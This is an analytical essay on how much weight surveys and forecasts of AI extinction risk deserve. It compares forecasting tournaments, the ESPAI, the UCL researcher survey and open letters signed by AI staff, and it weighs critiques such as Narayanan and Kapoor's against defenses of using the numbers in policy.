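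Another possibility is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field. On climate technology, that expectation made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

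The typical person in a comparison sample of educated members of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants, both experts and superforecasters, did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

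The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This large gain supports using medians from surveys such as the ESPAI, but the median forecast didn't beat the trend formula.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, from AI or other threats, so it can't yet settle the dispute between the worried experts and the skeptical superforecasters.

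### Good medians from careless answers

A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows that a group can be accurate even when some of its members barely thought about their answers. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024, mostly through its newsletter and social media. A year later, Epoch AI, a research organization, compared the predictions with what had happened. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they were far more worried than typical ESPAI respondents.

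| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
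| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. They were somewhat easier than they appear in the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey period, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

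The median forecast for RE-Bench missed by only 0.03, but some people predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score that the survey's background information allowed. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit. Several people with low forecasts gave hardly any reasons, and one called theirs a naive guess. Epoch AI also suspects that many respondents just picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, when forecasting public concern about technology. An accurate median is weak evidence that respondents had considered beliefs, because their errors can cancel out as long as they don't all lean the same way.

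Respondents' revenue forecasts tended to be too low. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, in line with past growth, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from "medium" to "high" in its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which it did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference could be due to chance. One year of results was too little to show which group had the better view of the long run.

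### From near tasks to extinction

Even a perfect record on narrow tasks would be little evidence that extinction estimates are accurate. The 2025 survey's respondents were fairly good at predicting AI's capabilities, but even a year ahead they misjudged how much money it would earn and how much the public would worry about it. Extinction depends on consequences like these over many decades, including how people respond to danger and whether they can control the systems they build.

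Waiting ten years wouldn't do much to test forecasts of extinction either. Suppose one researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years, spread evenly, and another thinks the chance is zero. The first gives humanity a 99.5% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second gives it 100%. If humanity survives those ten years, both forecasts will look almost equally good.

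Outcomes can test some of the beliefs behind an extinction estimate. A researcher who gives 1% because they think AI won't be able to do original mathematics this century should now reconsider, but the Riemann hypothesis result is almost no evidence against a 1% estimate based on the belief that engineers will keep capable systems under control. The ESPAI doesn't ask respondents for the reasons behind their extinction estimates, so nobody can tell which respondents should have changed their estimates after the recent results.

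The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views on existential risk, this time using forecasts made up to eight years ahead.

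## Forecasts, or a measure of opinion in the field

Since nobody can check the extinction estimates in time, their value depends on how people use them. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs a probability that is roughly right. Someone who wants to know whether worry about AI is common among researchers needs only sincere answers, even though these may be badly wrong as forecasts. The table lists four uses of the ESPAI and the faults that would make it useless for each.

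| Use | What it needs | Fatal | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability to put into a decision | An estimate on the right side of the point where the decision changes | An error that most respondents share, or wording that moves answers across that point | Individual errors that cancel out |
| Evidence that concern is common | Sincere answers from people typical of the field | Many people who write 5% and mean "no" | Inexact percentages and wrong forecasts |
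| A gauge of change over time | The same questions, put to similar people each time | A bias that grows or shrinks between editions | A bias that stays the same |
| A guide to where more analysis is worth doing | A rough ranking of topics, or signs of confusion | Important topics missing from the questionnaire | Contradictory answers, which can mark a topic that needs work |

### A probability to put into a decision

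Suppose a government is considering a safety program that costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk is *p* and the loss would be worth *L*, the program pays for itself when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

An unreliable probability is harmless here only if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Suppose the program removes 1% of the risk and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million. If the program costs $80 billion, it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. The ESPAI's 5% and the 0.38% from the XPT's superforecasters are both above that, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. If the program costs $800 billion, the threshold is 1% and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

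The ESPAI also supplies only *p*, while a decision depends just as much on *r*. One reader of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, pointed out that extinction estimates don't specify what people would do about the danger. A researcher might answer 1% because they expect strict regulation. Their low estimate would then support regulation, although it could be read as showing that regulation is unnecessary.

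Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to using these probabilities in policy at all. They argue mainly that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number without a method behind it isn't such a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence.

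Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability: past cases, theory and the forecaster's own judgment. Car insurers use past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event closely resembles one. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and the physics is well understood. There is no such theory for technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

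A good track record might make someone's judgment credible, but they argue that it can't be used to identify who exaggerates small risks. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

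That figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. Suppose instead that both forecast the same rare events, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and *c*, where *c* is 1%. Their scores then differ by *c*²/3 per question on average, with a variance of about *c*³/3. For the better forecaster to come out ahead 95% of the time, the number of questions has to be about

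1.645² × (*c*³/3) / (*c*²/3)² ≈ 8.1/*c* ≈ 800

A project with eight hundred questions about rare events would be large but possible. It still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare accidents carries over to forecasting extinction, so the argument from the lack of past cases still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harshest about surveys. They write that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from researchers, because averaging doesn't help if everyone shares a bias. They suspect that the bias is upwards, since people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is likely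 to increase it. The reader is right about that claim, but the objection doesn't justify the 5% figure.

Grace answers, in the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, that decisions about the future rest on guesses anyway. A government that lets a technology rush ahead is betting on a guess about its dangers, even if it never states one. Without a trustworthy model, Grace would often rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good argument against treating the risk as zero by default, but it doesn't help to choose between 5% and 0.38%, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. The FAQ recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

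In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus also defends probabilities for rare and unique events as useful for policy. According to a forum summary of the paper, stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who is consistently accurate about AI progress, and complements tools such as scenario planning. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, for much the same reason. The dispute is about forecasts of extinction, for which nobody will have a track record.

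The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A cheap program that is worth its cost whether the risk is 5% or 0.38% comes close to meeting that standard. They disagree with people worried about extinction over expensive measures, especially limits on AI development, and the ESPAI's number is too unreliable to settle whether those measures are justified.

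### Evidence that concern is common

Grace also argues that the survey refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. This argument holds even if every respondent was guessing, as long as many of them sincerely consider the danger real.

In the comments on Grace's presentation of the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers had been three times as likely as others to respond. The share giving extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance would fall from about 40% to about 18%, which is still a sizable minority. Christiano thought a bias that large was implausible.

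Christiano thought a bigger complication was that most respondents had given the subject little thought. On this reading, the typical machine-learning researcher's intuitive reaction is that a range of bad outcomes from AI is plausible. Policymakers may want to know about that opinion, but it is not the result of an investigation.

Some critics think that even this modest use does harm. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague notions distract from more urgent problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some in the field feel the same about the focus on existential risk. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at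 least one survey should ask. Van Erven objects to the effect of publishing the answers, so his complaint could be justified even if every answer were sincere.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Their absence might not matter for a forecast, since they may be no better at predicting technology. But it does matter for a measure of opinion, because the result depends on who counts as part of the field.

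Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. Each of the eleven scenarios was at least a substantial concern to over 30% of respondents. The survey therefore supports the claim that many researchers take the danger of such a catastrophe seriously, but not that they worry about it most.

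### Following change and choosing what to study

Christiano argued that even a serious bias in the sample would interfere less with comparisons between questions or between years. In one such comparison, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had rose from 49% of 167 in 2016 to 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the 21-point rise.

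Most of that rise came before ChatGPT. The share was already 68% in 2022 and rose by only 2 points the next year, so, like the extinction estimates, it didn't track news coverage of AI. This makes the question a better gauge of opinion than the HLMI date, which shifted by 13 years over the same period.

The survey can guide further work even where its answers contradict each other. For example, the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts suggests that someone should work out how automating tasks relates to automating jobs, though it is useless for predicting when either will happen. Thomas Dietterich, who declined the 2023 survey, doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. He wants funding for research into each risk and benefit. Grace also wants dedicated analysis, so the two disagree mainly about whether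 asking for numbers is a sensible first step.

However, a questionnaire can only show how respondents rank the topics it lists. Respondents could add their own scenario to the list of eleven, but only 115 did.

### Whether the attitudes fit together

If the ESPAI measures opinion, respondents' attitudes should make sense together. Some of the 2023 results look contradictory at first. In that survey, 11% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, and 44% said "to a large extent". Yet 70% wanted research that reduces AI's risks to get more priority.

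If *a*% of a group agrees with one statement and *b*% agrees with another, at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% must agree with both. AI Impacts asked some of these questions to different random subsets of respondents, so the minimum in the table is an estimate for the whole sample.

| First view | Second view | Minimum holding both | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings (55%) | Safety research deserves more priority (70%) | 25% | No. The public may fear the wrong things while real risks go unstudied. |
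| Good outcomes of HLMI are more likely than bad ones (68%) | An extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance (58%) | 26% | No. A hopeful person can still see a serious danger. |
| Faster progress would make me more optimistic (39%) | Safety research deserves more priority (70%) | 9% | Only if faster progress would leave too little time for the research. |
| Concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings (55%) | AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment (47%) | 2% | Nearly. The person would have to think that others are right to worry but have the wrong reasons. |

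Only one pair of answers comes close to a contradiction, and the totals don't require anyone to have given both, since the 2% overlap they imply is within sampling error of zero.

Grace and colleagues also described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. These answers are compatible, just as a doctor can believe that aging is one of the most important problems in medicine and still think that a year of work would achieve more on malaria. They also don't conflict with the 70%, because "safety research" covers many other risks and a problem can deserve more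 effort than it gets now without being the best one to work on.

A respondent who gave extinction a 50% chance and wanted less safety research would be giving conflicting answers. Researchers should be able to count such respondents in the anonymized data, since nearly everyone answered an extinction question and about half answered the one about safety research.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, giving each the same nine statements. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both, which is reasonable for someone who hears others put the risk at 50% but believes it is 5%. Concern about catastrophic risks is harder to reconcile with the view that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% accepted. At least 19% must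 have agreed with both of these statements, and to be consistent they would need to have in mind a catastrophe from less capable systems.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that risks are overstated and that we can always switch AI off, and to want powerful AI sooner. Others, who expected AI to develop its own drives, put more weight on safety. The links between beliefs are fairly weak. Field counted any significant correlation of at least 0.25, so one belief may account for as little as 6% of the variation in another. The sample's few safety researchers may again have produced part of the pattern.

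Consistent attitudes make it less likely that people answered at random, but they don't show that anyone had thought the matter through. A general liking or dislike for AI would also make a person's answers consistent.

### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. They argue that this hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. This criticism is partly unfair, since the ESPAI's list of eleven scenarios includes everyday harms, and its published results show how much respondents disagree. But the team's alternative is a useful comparison.

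In June and July 2024, a research team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints and analyzed 4,260 responses. The people contacted included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it, so they were a broader group than the ESPAI's. Of the respondents, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said the risks outweigh the benefits. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic.

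| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The ESPAI's list omits both public misunderstanding and hype, as its critics would predict. An open question is also useful for studying belief because respondents have to name the worry themselves. On Zaller and Feldman's theory, though, the answer may just reflect what was on the person's mind that day.

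In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges that the share of respondents who named extinction as their biggest worry about AI, 3%, "doesn't tell the full story", since more people mentioned control or alignment. A more basic problem with the headline is that this figure would be 0% if every researcher considered extinction the second most worrying thing about AI.

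The 3% therefore doesn't contradict the ESPAI's 5%. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation as the greater worry. The rough order is also the same in both surveys, since the ESPAI's respondents ranked false information well above a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Researchers who view AI positively can also be concerned about it. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the same survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Similarly, most ESPAI respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

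People can make up answers to questions about attitudes too. In the UCL team's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but the survey didn't define the term, so they could have been agreeing with quite different claims. The main advantage of attitude questions is that readers are unlikely to mistake an answer like "I worry most about misuse" for a measured probability.

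### What a signature shows

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that experts who only want to signal that a risk is significant should say so in words. They praise the bluntness of a 2023 statement that called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though they strongly disagree with it. People may also think harder before signing a public statement than before answering a survey question.

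Interviews with signatories of an open letter on AI suggest caution in inferring what people believe from what they endorse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risk, published the letter in March 2023, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, contacted 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read all of it.

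The signatories wanted to draw the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution. All of them thought that AI was developing too fast. Their signatures were therefore good evidence of the general direction of their views, but poor evidence that they agreed with the text. Similarly, the ESPAI's answers may be better evidence that researchers are uneasy than that they believe the risk is 5%.

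*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from employees of leading AI companies, published in July with over 1,100 signatures. It warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow beyond people's power to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, but ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as doing so. Readers can overstate survey results just as easily, by treating a median answer as a consensus.

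The signatories know the technology well, and 76 of them added comments, some giving reasons. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI's capabilities. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Schulman's reason concerns the effect of a public statement, and someone could share it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

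Signatures have biases that an anonymous survey avoids. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so some employees may have felt encouraged to sign too. An employee could also favor coordination for commercial reasons, since, according to the letter, competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The letter also gave people who disagreed no way to record their disagreement. Without knowing how many employees read it and declined to sign, nobody can tell from the 1,171 signatures what share of employees agree with it.

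Respondents to the ESPAI, by contrast, can disagree in private, but they may never have considered the question before. A survey could combine the strengths of both by sending the letter's request to a random sample of employees at the same companies, giving them a week to think, and letting them agree or disagree anonymously.
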